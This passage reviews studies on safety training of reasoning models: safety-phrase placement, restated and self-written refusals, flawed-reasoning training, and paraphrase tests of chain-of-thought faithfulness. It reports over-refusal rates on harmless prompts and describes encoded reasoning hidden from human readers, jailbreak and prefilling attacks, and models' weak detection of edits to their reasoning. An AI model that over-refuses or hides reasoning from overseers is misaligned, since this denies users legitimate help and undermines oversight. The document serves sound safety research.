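Safety phrases appear to have less effect when they come late. Jeung and colleagues placed "Wait, lastly we need to think about safety" at the end of an untrained model's chain and compared it with SafePath's phrase at the start. With the late phrase, harmfulness on StrongREJECT was 30.4 points higher for the 7B model and 18.1 points higher for the 8B model. That implies rates of about 45% and 28%, not far below the unaltered models' 49.2% and 37.3%. Jeung and colleagues attribute the gap to position, but they also changed the wording. Using the same sentence in both places would isolate the effect of position. The comparison doesn't favour any of the hypotheses about wording, but it shows that a sentence about safety can have little effect once the model has finished reasoning.

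A phrase can work better if the software also removes the harmful text before it. In *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a second model checked the text as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, wrote it. When the checker found something unsafe, the software deleted the last 40 tokens and asked Qwen to criticise its response, starting with a set phrase. The share of harmful responses was 4.53% with "oh I'm sorry, I just realized" and 4.44% with "wait". Hu and colleagues conclude that the method is "not highly sensitive to the exact phrasing", as long as the phrase prompts the model to reflect.

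The phrase could make little difference in this comparison. When the software deleted the text and simply let the model try again, 10.06% of responses were harmful. The instruction to reflect alone lowered this to 5.79%, and adding the apology lowered it by only another 1.26 points. The apology without the instruction gave 6.09%, so a phrase can have a sizeable effect by itself, but Hu and colleagues did not test "wait" without the instruction. Both phrases signal a change of mind, so the result is consistent with an effect of meaning and is weak evidence against dependence on an exact phrase. It doesn't test the marker hypothesis, because the model was never trained on either phrase.

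In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue that a long reasoning chain draws the model's attention away from the original request. They therefore repeat the request between the chain and the answer, without adding a safety reminder. They compared this with a fixed reminder to check whether the response is safe and refuse if the request is harmful, and with a short summary of the request followed by a similar reminder.

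They tested these additions on 520 harmful requests under three attacks, which reverse the text, make the request more persuasive or hide words in pictures made of characters. They also used AIME 2024 problems with a distracting sentence added. The table gives the average refusal rate, where higher is better, and the mathematics score, both in percent:

| Text added after the chain | Refusals, Qwen3-8B | Refusals, Qwen3-14B | AIME, Qwen3-8B | AIME, Qwen3-14B |
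|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 53.8 | 25.0 | 43.3 |
| Fixed reminder | 63.6 | 60.1 | 24.6 | 42.9 |
| Summary and reminder | 60.8 | 56.0 | 27.1 | 45.0 |
| The request again | 61.8 | 58.5 | 28.3 | 46.3 |

The fixed reminder produced the most refusals, but repeating the request produced nearly three quarters of that gain on both models. The remaining difference of less than two points could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the reminder works by directly encouraging refusal, while repeating the request brings the model's attention back to it. The mathematics scores fit this account, since repeating the problem helped and the safety reminder did not. They also write that the reminder slightly reduced accuracy, but on AIME the drop was one answer in 240.

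The models had no training on the reminder, so its effect probably comes from its meaning. But most of the improvement doesn't require a phrase about safety, and adding one doesn't always help. The summary with a reminder contained the gist of the request and an instruction to refuse, yet it led to fewer refusals than either the fixed reminder or the repeated request. Wu and colleagues did not try an irrelevant sentence in the same position, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from interrupting the model before it answers.

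## Training on reworded, self-written and flawed reasoning

SafePath and AltTrain repeat a fixed phrase in their training data. Other researchers varied the whole reasoning chain. Some had the model restate existing safety chains or write its own, and others put mistakes into the reasoning for the model to correct. These methods generally kept models safe or made them safer. This may be because varied wording gives the model no single phrase to memorise. Training on text close to the model's own style may also disturb the model less, and practice at recovering from bad reasoning may help regardless of the wording.

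### Restating a whole template

In distribution-grounded refinement, the model rewrites its training data before training starts. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues gave the reasoning model s1.1-7B each safety chain and asked it to express the reasoning in its own words, and did the same with the answers. They kept the original text when a rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or contained phrases such as "rephrase" or "in other words", which suggested that the model was commenting on the task.

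They applied this to the direct-refusal data, to STAR-1 and to R1-ACT, the template data of AltTrain's predecessor. The R1-ACT experiment is the closest available test of rewording a complete safety template. The table gives the results in percent, with safe responses averaged over JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak:

| Training data | Safe responses | BeaverTails harmfulness | Reasoning |
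|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 38.3 | 55.1 | 57.8 |
| Direct refusal, original | 99.5 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Direct refusal, restated | 96.3 | 1.9 | 48.7 |
| STAR-1, original | 98.4 | 17.1 | 40.7 |
| STAR-1, restated | 98.1 | 4.8 | 44.1 |
| R1-ACT, original | 98.4 | 40.0 | 21.1 |
| R1-ACT, restated | 98.4 | 39.9 | 42.3 |

Restating R1-ACT made no measurable difference to safety. The models trained on the original and restated versions both responded safely to 97 of 100 JailbreakBench requests, 307 of 313 in StrongREJECT and all 250 in WildJailbreak, and their BeaverTails results differed by one response in 1,000. Separately trained models seldom produce such similar results. One possible reason is that R1-ACT's harmful examples have no final answer. If the trained models also left their answers empty, the automatic judges had little more than the request to classify, and would have rated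 both models nearly the same. That might also explain why models that responded safely to every WildJailbreak request scored only 40% on BeaverTails.

The restated chains differ from the originals in structure as well as wording. In one published example, about a request to simulate waterboarding, the original chain follows the usual three steps and ends with the stock sentence. The restated chain opens with "The request is refused", explains why, and ends by repeating that the request is refused. In a harmless example, the restated chain drops the sentence "I think this instruction is not harmful" and goes straight to the subject. If these examples are typical, the model stayed safe without the stock sentence or the fixed order of steps. That counts against In and colleagues' structural explanation as much as against the idea that the model memorised an exact phrase. It doesn't rule out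 the model relying on some other marker, such as "the request is refused", which may recur throughout the new data.

Some of the old wording may also remain, since Xie and colleagues don't report how many rewrites they rejected. If they rejected 5%, about 43 of the 859 harmful examples would still end with the stock sentence. That might be enough to make the model safer, because in a separate experiment, training on ten original R1-ACT examples raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 88.4%. Leaving out every example whose rewrite failed would remove this doubt.

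### What restating changed

Restating mainly improved reasoning. It doubled the average score with R1-ACT from 21.1% to 42.3%, still well below the untrained model's 57.8%. The original data reduced reasoning performance far more here than in the tests by In and colleagues. The two groups used different models, and Xie and colleagues retrained all of the model's weights, while In and colleagues used low-rank adapters.

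Xie and colleagues attribute the recovery to the model's own style. When they trained on 600 direct refusals and increased the share that had been restated from none to all, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The trained models' answers to mathematics problems also became more like the untrained model's. This similarity adds little evidence, because a model that starts refusing mathematics problems will write different answers and get them wrong. The rise in accuracy is more persuasive, but restating also replaced one repeated sentence with many different ones, so variety could have produced the same rise.

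Restating the direct refusals made the models less safe. Safe responses to WildJailbreak prompts fell from 98.8% to 91.2% on the 7B model and from 91.6% to 82.0% on the 32B model, both by more than three standard errors. The repeated sentence evidently gave some protection that the varied wording did not, much as a single stock refusal did for Mistral in Kim and Kim's experiment. It may have done so by making the model refuse more of everything. The 7B model trained on the original direct refusals refused 50.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, but there are no over-refusal figures for any model trained on restated data, so we can't tell whether restating made the models better at distinguishing harmful requests or only changed how often they refuse.

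The paper's figures don't fit well with its explanation that fixed templates cause over-refusal. The model trained on STAR-1, whose reasoning chains vary from request to request, refused 50.8% of harmless prompts. The model trained on R1-ACT, which has a fixed template but also includes 100 harmless examples, refused 18.8%.

With low-rank adapters, training on the original direct refusals left safe responses at 38.3%, while training on the restated ones raised them to 98.7%. But the model trained on the original refusals scored exactly the same as the untrained model on all three safety sets, which suggests that its training barely took effect. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that wording can determine whether a model learns to refuse at all, and the experiment needs repeating with a higher learning rate.

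### Refusals the model writes itself

*ThinkSafe*, by Lee, Park and colleagues, trains a model on its own reasoning instead of existing chains. The researchers put an instruction before each harmful request: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." They recorded the model's reasoning and refusal, kept the responses that Llama Guard judged safe, deleted the instruction and fine-tuned the model on the remaining requests and responses. For harmless requests, they recorded the model's ordinary responses.

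Their argument for self-written text is that it requires the smallest change to the model. Let p be the probabilities that the untrained model gives to its possible responses, α the share of those responses that pass the safety filter, and p⁺ the same probabilities restricted to the responses that pass. For any distribution r of safe training responses,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺),

where KL is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The first term is unavoidable. If half of the model's responses pass, it is log 2, or about 0.69. The second term is zero only if the training responses follow the same distribution as the model's own safe ones, so a teacher that writes differently adds to the cost. For harmful requests, ThinkSafe only approximates this ideal, because the added instruction changes what the model writes. The equation also says nothing about how safe the trained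 model will be.

ThinkSafe reduced harmfulness on every model and had little effect on reasoning. Averaged over StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, harmfulness fell from 57.9% to 39.2% on R1-7B, from 52.0% to 24.9% on R1-8B and from 26.0% to 5.6% on Qwen3-8B. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed below 2% on all three. Reasoning scores changed by less than half a point on the two R1 models and rose by 2.3 points on Qwen3-8B. On R1-8B, the teacher-written chains of STAR-1 reduced harmfulness further, to 14.1%, but with 12% over-refusal.

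Lee and colleagues also compared ThinkSafe with SafePath on Qwen3-8B, using the same prompts for both. They report "average harm" of 4.50% for ThinkSafe and 11.50% for SafePath, but that average includes over-refusal on XSTest. Without XSTest, the figures are 5.6% and 14.7%. SafePath's figure was 27.1% with its usual 400 examples, so training on a fixed phrase benefited greatly from more data. The comparison can't show that varied wording is better than fixed wording, because SafePath trains the model only on its fixed phrase, whereas ThinkSafe trains it on a whole reasoning chain and a refusal.

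The reasoning in those refusals mattered on most models. When the researchers deleted it and kept only the refusals, the average of harm and over-refusal rose from 29.5% to 44.4% on R1-7B and from 19.1% to 33.7% on R1-8B, but fell slightly on the smallest Qwen3 model, from 29.6% to 27.0%. The reasoning did not clearly need to include an explicit assessment of the request, since on that same small model, instructions to evaluate the risk or examine the user's intent before refusing produced worse training data than the plain instruction to refuse.

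### Style and variety

Self-written text is closer to the model's style, but it isn't necessarily more varied. Lee and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1's. Text as predictable as ThinkSafe's could well be repetitive. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that a model given a set of safety rules wrote shorter, more cautious and less diverse responses. Self-written refusals may therefore also contain recurring phrases that a model could memorise.

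Lee and colleagues ran the best test of style by swapping training text between model families. They generated refusals with Qwen3-1.7B and R1-1.5B, using the same instruction, and trained each model on the other's text. R1-1.5B's combined average of harm and over-refusal fell by 14.3 points with Qwen's text, compared with 8.0 points with its own. But Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after training on R1's text, compared with half a point after training on its own. Larger models showed a similar pattern. A model's own style therefore seems to protect its reasoning but isn't needed for safety. Qwen's refusals may simply have been better, since the safety filter rejected 3.3% of them and 12.9% of R1-1.5B's.

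Training on text in the model's own style is not enough for safety either. In one test, the researchers left out the instruction to refuse and kept only prompts for which all five of the model's responses were safe. The text was entirely the model's own, but the combined average on Qwen3-8B rose from 19.6% to 21.3%. This procedure mostly selects requests the model already handles safely, so the model learns little from them.

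Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, reproduced ThinkSafe and went a step further with a method called OPSA. The model responds to each request without any instruction, and a frozen copy of it, which does have an instruction to refuse harmful requests, assigns its own probabilities to every next token. Training moves the model towards the copy's probabilities, so there is no fixed text to imitate. Averages over five models were as follows, in percent:

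| Source of the training text | Harmfulness | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, WildJailbreak | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 54.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 68.3 |
| A teacher (SafeChain) | 41.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 63.8 |
| The model, in advance (ThinkSafe) | 17.2 | 2.0 | 17.7 | 64.8 |
| The model, during training (OPSA) | 12.5 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 67.9 |

The large drop in harmfulness between SafeChain and ThinkSafe can't be attributed to style, because SafeChain's teacher wasn't instructed to refuse. ThinkSafe's over-refusal rate was only 2.0% on XSTest but 17.7% on harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which resemble jailbreaks, so its models may partly be reacting to how a prompt looks.

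Token-level measurements help explain why safety and reasoning respond differently to style. In Fu and colleagues' analysis of Qwen3-0.6B, the copy differed most from the model in the first ten tokens of a response, and the difference faded after about thirty. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that about 80% of the training loss in this kind of method falls on about 8% of the tokens, and that style shifts irrelevant to safety contaminate the signal and distort the model's general abilities. A few tokens could therefore account for most of the safety gain, while the style of the rest affects how well the model reasons afterwards.

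### Small deviations and perfect scripts

Examples of flawless reasoning give a model no practice at recovering from an error. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdvChain* that this makes safety training fragile. A model trained on such examples may start safely, make one small concession and then continue in the same direction, which they call the snowball effect.

To measure it, they split the chains of R1-7B and its STAR-1 version into steps and had GPT-4o score each step from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). They then selected chains that began safely but ended in a harmful answer. The average score rose smoothly from below 1.5 to above 4 by the final steps. Some rise was inevitable, given how they chose the chains. The result shows that models can abandon a safe start, but not that small errors grow step by step, because chains that turn suddenly at different points would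 also produce a smooth average.

The training data consist of 1,000 reasoning chains, each with an inserted mistake and correction. For each of 800 harmful requests, a teacher model took an existing STAR-1 chain and added a passage that begins to justify complying, then one that rejects this justification and returns to the refusal. For 200 harmless requests, the mistake is needless caution, and the correction returns to helping. The model learns to reproduce the entire chain, including the mistake.

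Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a model could recover from a mistake it had not made. They took 150 safe chains, had a teacher insert a turn towards compliance, and let each model continue from there. The table shows the results for R1-7B as percentages. RealSafe-R1 is a version of R1-7B that other researchers trained on 15,000 ordinary safety examples.

| Version of R1-7B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Altered reasoning | Over-refusal |
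|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 51.0 | 26.0 | 74.7 | 16.8 |
| STAR-1 | 8.0 | 17.3 | 54.7 | 42.0 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 14.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvChain | 4.5 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 18.0 |

STAR-1 is a fairly close control for AdvChain, because both use the same harmful requests and original chains. The 45-point difference between them on altered reasoning is much too large to be due to chance. But the test inserts mistakes in the same way as AdvChain's training data, which gives AdvChain an advantage. RealSafe-R1 was nearly as resistant without any training in correcting mistakes, and its difference from AdvChain could be due to chance, but RealSafe-R1 also refused two thirds of harmless prompts. On Qwen3-4B, AdvChain did only slightly better than STAR-1 (8.7% against 12.7%), and this difference could also be due to chance.

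The lower over-refusal may come from the harmless requests in AdvChain's training data rather than from learning to correct excessive caution. AdvChain's data include 200 such requests, and the STAR-1 training set has none. Zhu and colleagues varied the proportions of harmful and harmless examples and found that more harmless ones reduced over-refusal while more harmful ones reduced attack success, as one would expect even if the chains contained no mistakes. Training on the same 800 harmful and 200 harmless requests without the inserted passages would show how much the corrections contribute.

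### Rewarding recovery

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, measured how much models depend on the start of their reasoning. They took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning for each StrongREJECT request, gave them to another model as if they were its own, and let it continue. When the words came from R1-1.5B, the least safe of the DeepSeek models, the average share of safe responses from the four larger ones fell from 58.4% to 37.1%. When they came from R1-32B, the safest, the average for the four smaller ones rose from 43.9% to 63.8%. The paper reports these changes as a 36.4% drop and a 91.7% rise, which are averages of each model's relative change. Much of the 91.7% comes from R1-1.5B, which improved from 14.0% to 51.1%.

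Their training method, RECAP, was first released in October 2025. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and a reward determines which become more likely. The training set has 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For half of the harmful and harmless requests, the chain opens with up to 500 words of flawed reasoning from another model, which leans towards compliance if the request is harmful and towards refusal if it is harmless. The model then writes 16 continuations. Each gets a reward R for its final response, which the procedure converts to an advantage,

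A = (R − mean) / standard deviation,

taken over the 16. If four continuations recover and earn 1 and the other twelve earn 0, the advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58. Training makes the recoveries more likely and the failures less so. It applies only to the words that the model wrote, so unlike AdvChain, RECAP never trains the model to produce the flawed passage.

The table gives the results for R1-8B, averaged over three runs. The first three columns show the percentage of safe responses, and the last shows how often the model helped with harmless XSTest prompts. All the trained models used the same 5,000 prompts.

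| Training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, flawed opening | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 90.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5 | 57.5 | 71.6 | 80.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 |

RECAP improved safety even when the reasoning was unaltered, as on WildJailbreak, without increasing over-refusal. On R1-14B, the share of safe responses after a flawed opening rose from 49.2% to 80.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 98.1% with RECAP. Math scores held steady on both models.

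### Isolating the practice at correction

Unlike most of the other comparisons, RECAP's can separate the effect of practice at correction from the effects of wording and style. In both conditions, the model trains on continuations it wrote in its own style, for the same requests and with the same rewards, so the only difference is whether it trains with flawed openings.

Peng and colleagues also tried safe openings from STAR-1 on the same harmful requests. The resulting model was less safe than one trained with no openings, while flawed openings made the model safer. Safe openings probably made refusal so easy that there was little left to learn. The style of the flawed openings hardly mattered. On Qwen3-4B, openings from a small Llama model and from R1-7B gave results within a point of each other on every test. These results are the best evidence in any of these studies that practice at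 correction has an effect of its own, because safe openings should also have helped if varied text at the start of the chain were enough.

Models can resist altered reasoning without practice at correcting mistakes, however. Fu and colleagues forced models to begin their responses to 159 HarmBench requests with an unsafe opening. ThinkSafe, whose data contain no deliberate mistakes, reduced the attack's success rate from 13.0% to 0.2% on Qwen3-8B and from 53.2% to 14.3% on R1-1.5B. OPSA reduced it further, to 0% and 3.6%. OPSA may include some practice at correction, because the model sometimes starts an unsafe response during training and the frozen copy then steers it back towards refusal.

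It is also unclear whether RECAP works by teaching models to write corrections. Models trained with it reconsider their reasoning more often, in 74.2% of WildJailbreak responses compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But Peng and colleagues also replaced the entire chain with flawed reasoning and closed it, so that the model couldn't correct the reasoning before answering. R1-8B still responded safely to 98.1% of StrongREJECT requests after RECAP, compared with 70.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

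None of these studies tested whether models still refuse when a safety sentence in their reasoning is paraphrased at run time. RECAP's models probably would, since they refuse even when the chain argues for complying. But if a model refuses whatever its chain contains, its refusal doesn't depend on the meaning of the reasoning or on its wording.

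## Rewording the reasoning of an already trained model

Run-time tests change a trained model's reasoning while it is answering. Most use mathematics or exam questions, because researchers originally designed the tests to check whether a chain of thought accurately reflects how a model reaches its answer. The same methods work for refusal, with some of the same difficulties.

### The paraphrase test

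Lanham, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They were looking for encoded reasoning, in which the choice of words or punctuation carries information that helps the model but that a human reader can't see. If a chain contains such hidden information, rewording the chain should remove it and make the answers worse.

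The experiment used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A language model reworded the first sentence of a reasoning chain, then the first two, and so on, without seeing the question, so it could not steer the text towards the right answer. The chat model then wrote the rest of the chain and answered. Whole chains were not reworded, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and a paraphrase would repeat it.

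Accuracy hardly changed on almost all the tasks, and Lanham and colleagues conclude that the phrasing is unlikely to encode anything the model needs. But this is weak evidence on most of the tasks, because rewording the chain can't do much damage when the model would have given the same answer without it. Reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on a set of algebra problems, but it raised accuracy by less than 5 points on six other sets and lowered it on the remaining one. On three of the sets, cutting the chain short changed fewer than 10% of the answers.

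Both difficulties matter for a safety template. AltTrain's stock sentence comes after a verdict that the request is harmful, so rewording only the sentence leaves the verdict where the model can read it. A model that would refuse without any reasoning will pass the test regardless of the sentence's wording.

### A score for dependence on wording

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned the test into a score called paraphrasability. Let p_orig be the probability that a model gives to its answer after its own chain, and p_para the probability of the same answer after a reworded chain. The score is

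Para = (log p_para − log p_orig) / −(log p_para + log p_orig).

A score of zero means that rewording made no difference, and a score near −1 means that it made the answer much less likely.

Because the score compares logarithms, it is very sensitive when a model is nearly certain. A fall in probability from 99% to 90% scores −0.83, while a fall from 90% to 50% scores only −0.74. Safety-trained models are often nearly certain to refuse, so a low score could reflect a change that barely affects how often they comply. The score also tracks only one exact answer, which suits a number or a date. But a refusal can be worded in many ways, so a model that only switched from one apology to another would score badly. The probability of any refusal would be a better measure.

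To check that the score works, Liu and colleagues trained models to depend on wording. They fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on 5,000 examples for each of three tasks, including calendar arithmetic, and used a fixed codebook to replace the numbers and key terms in the reasoning chains. As training went on, these models' scores diverged from those of models trained on ordinary chains. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model depend on wording, and paraphrasing the chain at run time can reveal this dependence.

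However, the signal weakened as training went on, most visibly on a task about finding the largest island in a grid. This may be partly because the researchers had trouble teaching the code without losing accuracy. The weakening is a concern for testing AltTrain because its models went through their data 15 times, while the coded models went through theirs once. Liu and colleagues also reworded whole chains, so a chain could score well just because it states its answer outright.

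### What a paraphrase removes

Paraphrasing a reasoning chain can remove more than its original wording. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic problems that every model had already solved. They interrupted each model's chain at five points and made one of seven changes. Some changes were harmless, such as a paraphrase, and others were disruptive, such as a false fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own chain eight times.

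The models nearly always recovered, even from the false facts. Paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, although accuracy generally stayed high. Von Recum and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of doubt. In unaltered chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". This fell to 6.8% in the paraphrased text and was 7.6% in what the models wrote next, so they kept the more confident style. The chains of three distilled DeepSeek models also became about 60% shorter.

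The amount of new text might explain the drop, because the paraphrase replaced everything the model had written so far, while the other changes affected only the latest step. Adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised the share of logic problems that the models reliably solved by 3.0 points, which fits the doubt explanation. But adding it after the Wikipedia paragraph helped about as much.

In safety tests, paraphrasing risks removing the point at which a model reconsiders. RECAP, for example, rewards models for recovering from a bad start, and a recovery may well begin with a word like "wait". If a paraphraser removes that word and the model then complies, the result is weak evidence of whether the model had memorised a safety phrase. Swapping AltTrain's one stock sentence avoids this problem because the sentence expresses no doubt, but rewording a long, natural chain like those in STAR-1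 does not.

### Whether models notice the edit

A run-time test could also mislead if the model recognised that someone had edited its reasoning and behaved differently as a result. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* with four large open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They warned the models that someone might have altered their reasoning, then asked whether this had happened. They had altered half of the chains, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

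Accuracy was mostly a little above 50%, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the chain. When they paraphrased the first half and let the model finish, accuracy was often no better than guessing. Without a warning, the models did not comment on the changes. These tests could have missed a modest ability, though, because accuracy has to exceed about 57% on 200 questions to differ significantly from chance, and about 68% on the 30 questions in one of the three sets.

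The models did even worse at locating a paraphrase. Napa and colleagues told them that one step had changed, and how. On a set of general knowledge questions, the models found an irrelevant inserted sentence between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but a paraphrased step less than 10% of the time. In one of the rare successes, Kimi K2.5 had explained each answer option with a sentence beginning "This means", and it picked out the paraphrased step because that step broke the pattern.

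That exception is relevant to AltTrain. Its stock sentence doesn't recur within a chain, but it ends every harmful chain in the training data, so a different ending might stand out to the trained model in the same way. The results suggest that open models would rarely identify a reworded safety sentence as an edit, but a model can react to unexpected text without reporting it, so the edit could still change the model's behaviour.

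### How much the chain determines

Rewording can only matter if refusal depends on the chain. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured this dependence in four open models: the distilled R1-8B and R1-7B, Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment. They collected 1,946 distinct prompts, some clearly harmful and others borderline, from five public test sets. For this analysis they added 500 more borderline prompts, because some models, particularly GPT-OSS-20B, refused so many of the original ones.

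Each model wrote five chains per prompt and five answers per chain, for up to 25 answers per prompt. A judge scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance, without seeing the chain. The researchers then compared the standard deviation of the scores for all the answers to a prompt with the standard deviation for answers that follow the same chain, averaged over the five chains. If the chain determines the outcome, scores should vary much less within a chain than across all the answers.

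For the identity-theft request, for example, R1-8B wrote two chains that always led to full compliance and three that always led to refusal. Two fifths of the answers therefore score 1 and the rest score 0, which gives an overall standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49. Within each chain, all answers have the same score, so the standard deviation is 0. If refusal were random and didn't depend on the chain, the standard deviation within a chain would be nearly as large as the overall one.

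The averages over all prompts were as follows:

| Model | Average compliance score | Standard deviation, all answers | Standard deviation, one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain roughly halved the variation on the two R1 models and nearly eliminated it on GPT-OSS-20B. The effect must come from the chain's text, because only that text differs between two sets of answers to the same prompt.

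The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because five answers tend to vary less than 25 do. Suppose a model complied with a request 5% of the time whatever its chain contained. The standard deviation would average about 0.18 for sets of 25 answers but only 0.09 for sets of five, because a set of five usually contains no compliance. Part of the halving on the R1 models may come from this difference in sample size. But for all-or-nothing scores, the smaller sample can't reduce the standard deviation by more than about 60%, so it doesn't explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B. It also has little effect when outcomes are evenly split, as with the identity-theft request.

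The whole chain includes its conclusion, so a chain that ends with a decision to refuse will naturally lead to a refusal. The researchers had to split the chain into pieces to find out when the outcome is settled.

### Resampling sentence by sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the model only the prompt and sampled ten responses. They then added the first sentence of one of its reasoning chains, then the first two, and so on, sampling ten continuations each time. If the continuations vary a lot until a certain sentence is added and agree afterward, that sentence settled the outcome.

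This experiment covered R1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, with 32 prompts for each, chosen at random from those where the standard deviation of outcomes was at least 0.43 overall and averaged no more than 0.03 within a chain. If a prompt has five chains and each always leads to the same outcome, the chains must split three to two, because a four-to-one split gives a standard deviation of only 0.40. These are therefore the prompts on which the chain matters most, and they may be a small minority.

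On R1-8B, the variation fell sharply near the start of the chain, and in many cases it disappeared after the first sentence. On GPT-OSS-20B, it declined more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may explain the difference, because a student model that learns to imitate a teacher's chains may pick up the form of deliberation without its function. They note that the models also differ in size (8 billion and 20 billion parameters), so they can't attribute the difference to training alone.

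The prompts may also matter. The published examples for R1-8B include identity theft and a fake news story meant to cause panic. Those for GPT-OSS-20B include a request for a post against surrogacy and a question about which phrases might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm. A careful reader might need longer to decide how to respond to the second group. Running both models on the same prompts would help test this, but there may be few prompts that each model refuses about half the time.

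### Similar sentences, different speakers

Because the first sentence seemed so important on R1-8B, Yamaguchi and colleagues ran their prefilling experiment with opening sentences from the model's own reasoning chains. On the identity-theft request, the five openings they tried produced average compliance scores ranging from 0.00 to 0.98. They describe the openings as semantically very similar, which would suggest that refusal in this model depends on small details of wording.

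However, the sentences differ in who is asking. Some report that another person is asking about a crime, while in others the model takes up the question as if the crime were its own research topic. A reader would notice this difference, and it is relevant to safety because the second framing leaves the model with a problem to solve and no user to refuse.

This difference in framing accounts for most of the variation. The paper gives results for 28 opening sentences across six requests. Nine only report that someone is asking, and they score between 0.00 and 0.07 on R1-8B. In 14, the model takes on the task or question as its own, and these score between 0.18 and 0.99, averaging 0.75. The other five either promise to help the user or don't mention the content of the request, and none scores above 0.39.

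Closer paraphrases had much smaller effects. In six pairs, the sentences share a framing and differ only in details, such as "might" in place of "could" or "causes panic" in place of "leads to panic". Within these pairs, the scores on R1-8B differ by at most 0.17, which could be chance with only 15 continuations per sentence. The experiment could also have missed a real difference of 0.3 in some pairs. Still, it is better evidence of sensitivity to framing than of extreme sensitivity to wording.

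It is debatable whether some edits change the wording or the meaning. For example, on a request for a tutorial on stealing personal information, R1-8B scored 0.98 when it set out to determine how someone might go about stealing the data and 0.48 when it set out to determine how to steal it. The difference is more than four standard errors, though this is one of many possible comparisons. The more distant phrasing led to more compliance, perhaps because it resembles the opening of an ordinary explanation.

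The pattern largely held for R1-7B, which DeepSeek built from a different base model but trained on chains from the same teacher. No sentence's score differed by more than 0.40 between the two models, and the nine sentences that report a request all scored 0.15 or less on R1-7B. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited the link between openings and outcomes from DeepSeek-R1. The link could also be a general response to the meaning of the sentences, which any model might share. Testing the same openings on Qwen3-8B, which had a different teacher, would help distinguish these explanations.

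All of these results come from prompts that R1-8B already refused in some chains and answered in others. The opening sentence may make no difference on a request that the model always refuses or always answers.

### The format around the reasoning

Safety can also depend on text that the model doesn't write. Chat software wraps each message in a prompt template, also called a chat template, which marks who is speaking. These templates are unrelated to safety templates, but the evidence on them illustrates how training in one format can fail in another.

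Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, used five methods to repair chat models after harmful fine-tuning. In one test, they repaired Llama-2-7B in its usual chat format, and the repaired models complied with 2.4% to 30.9% of harmful requests in that format, depending on the method. In a minimal format, the same models complied with 19.7% to 42.3%. The original Llama-2 had a similar gap before the harmful fine-tuning, with 1.7% in its usual format and 18.6% in the minimal one, so the repair didn't create all of the dependence on format.

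Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, varied the format during training instead. They trained small chat models to imitate larger ones on harmless instructions, with or without chat markers, and tested them all with the markers. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate against Gemma-2-2B rose from 16.0% to 51.4% after training with the markers, but only to 19.2% after training without them.

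These studies concern chat formats in models that answer without a reasoning chain, so they are only indirect evidence that safety training could become tied to a fixed safety sentence in the reasoning.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have taken a model already trained on a safety template and reworded the stock sentence in its reasoning. In and colleagues reworded the sentence only by retraining. They have released their models and data, so other researchers could run the test without training anything.

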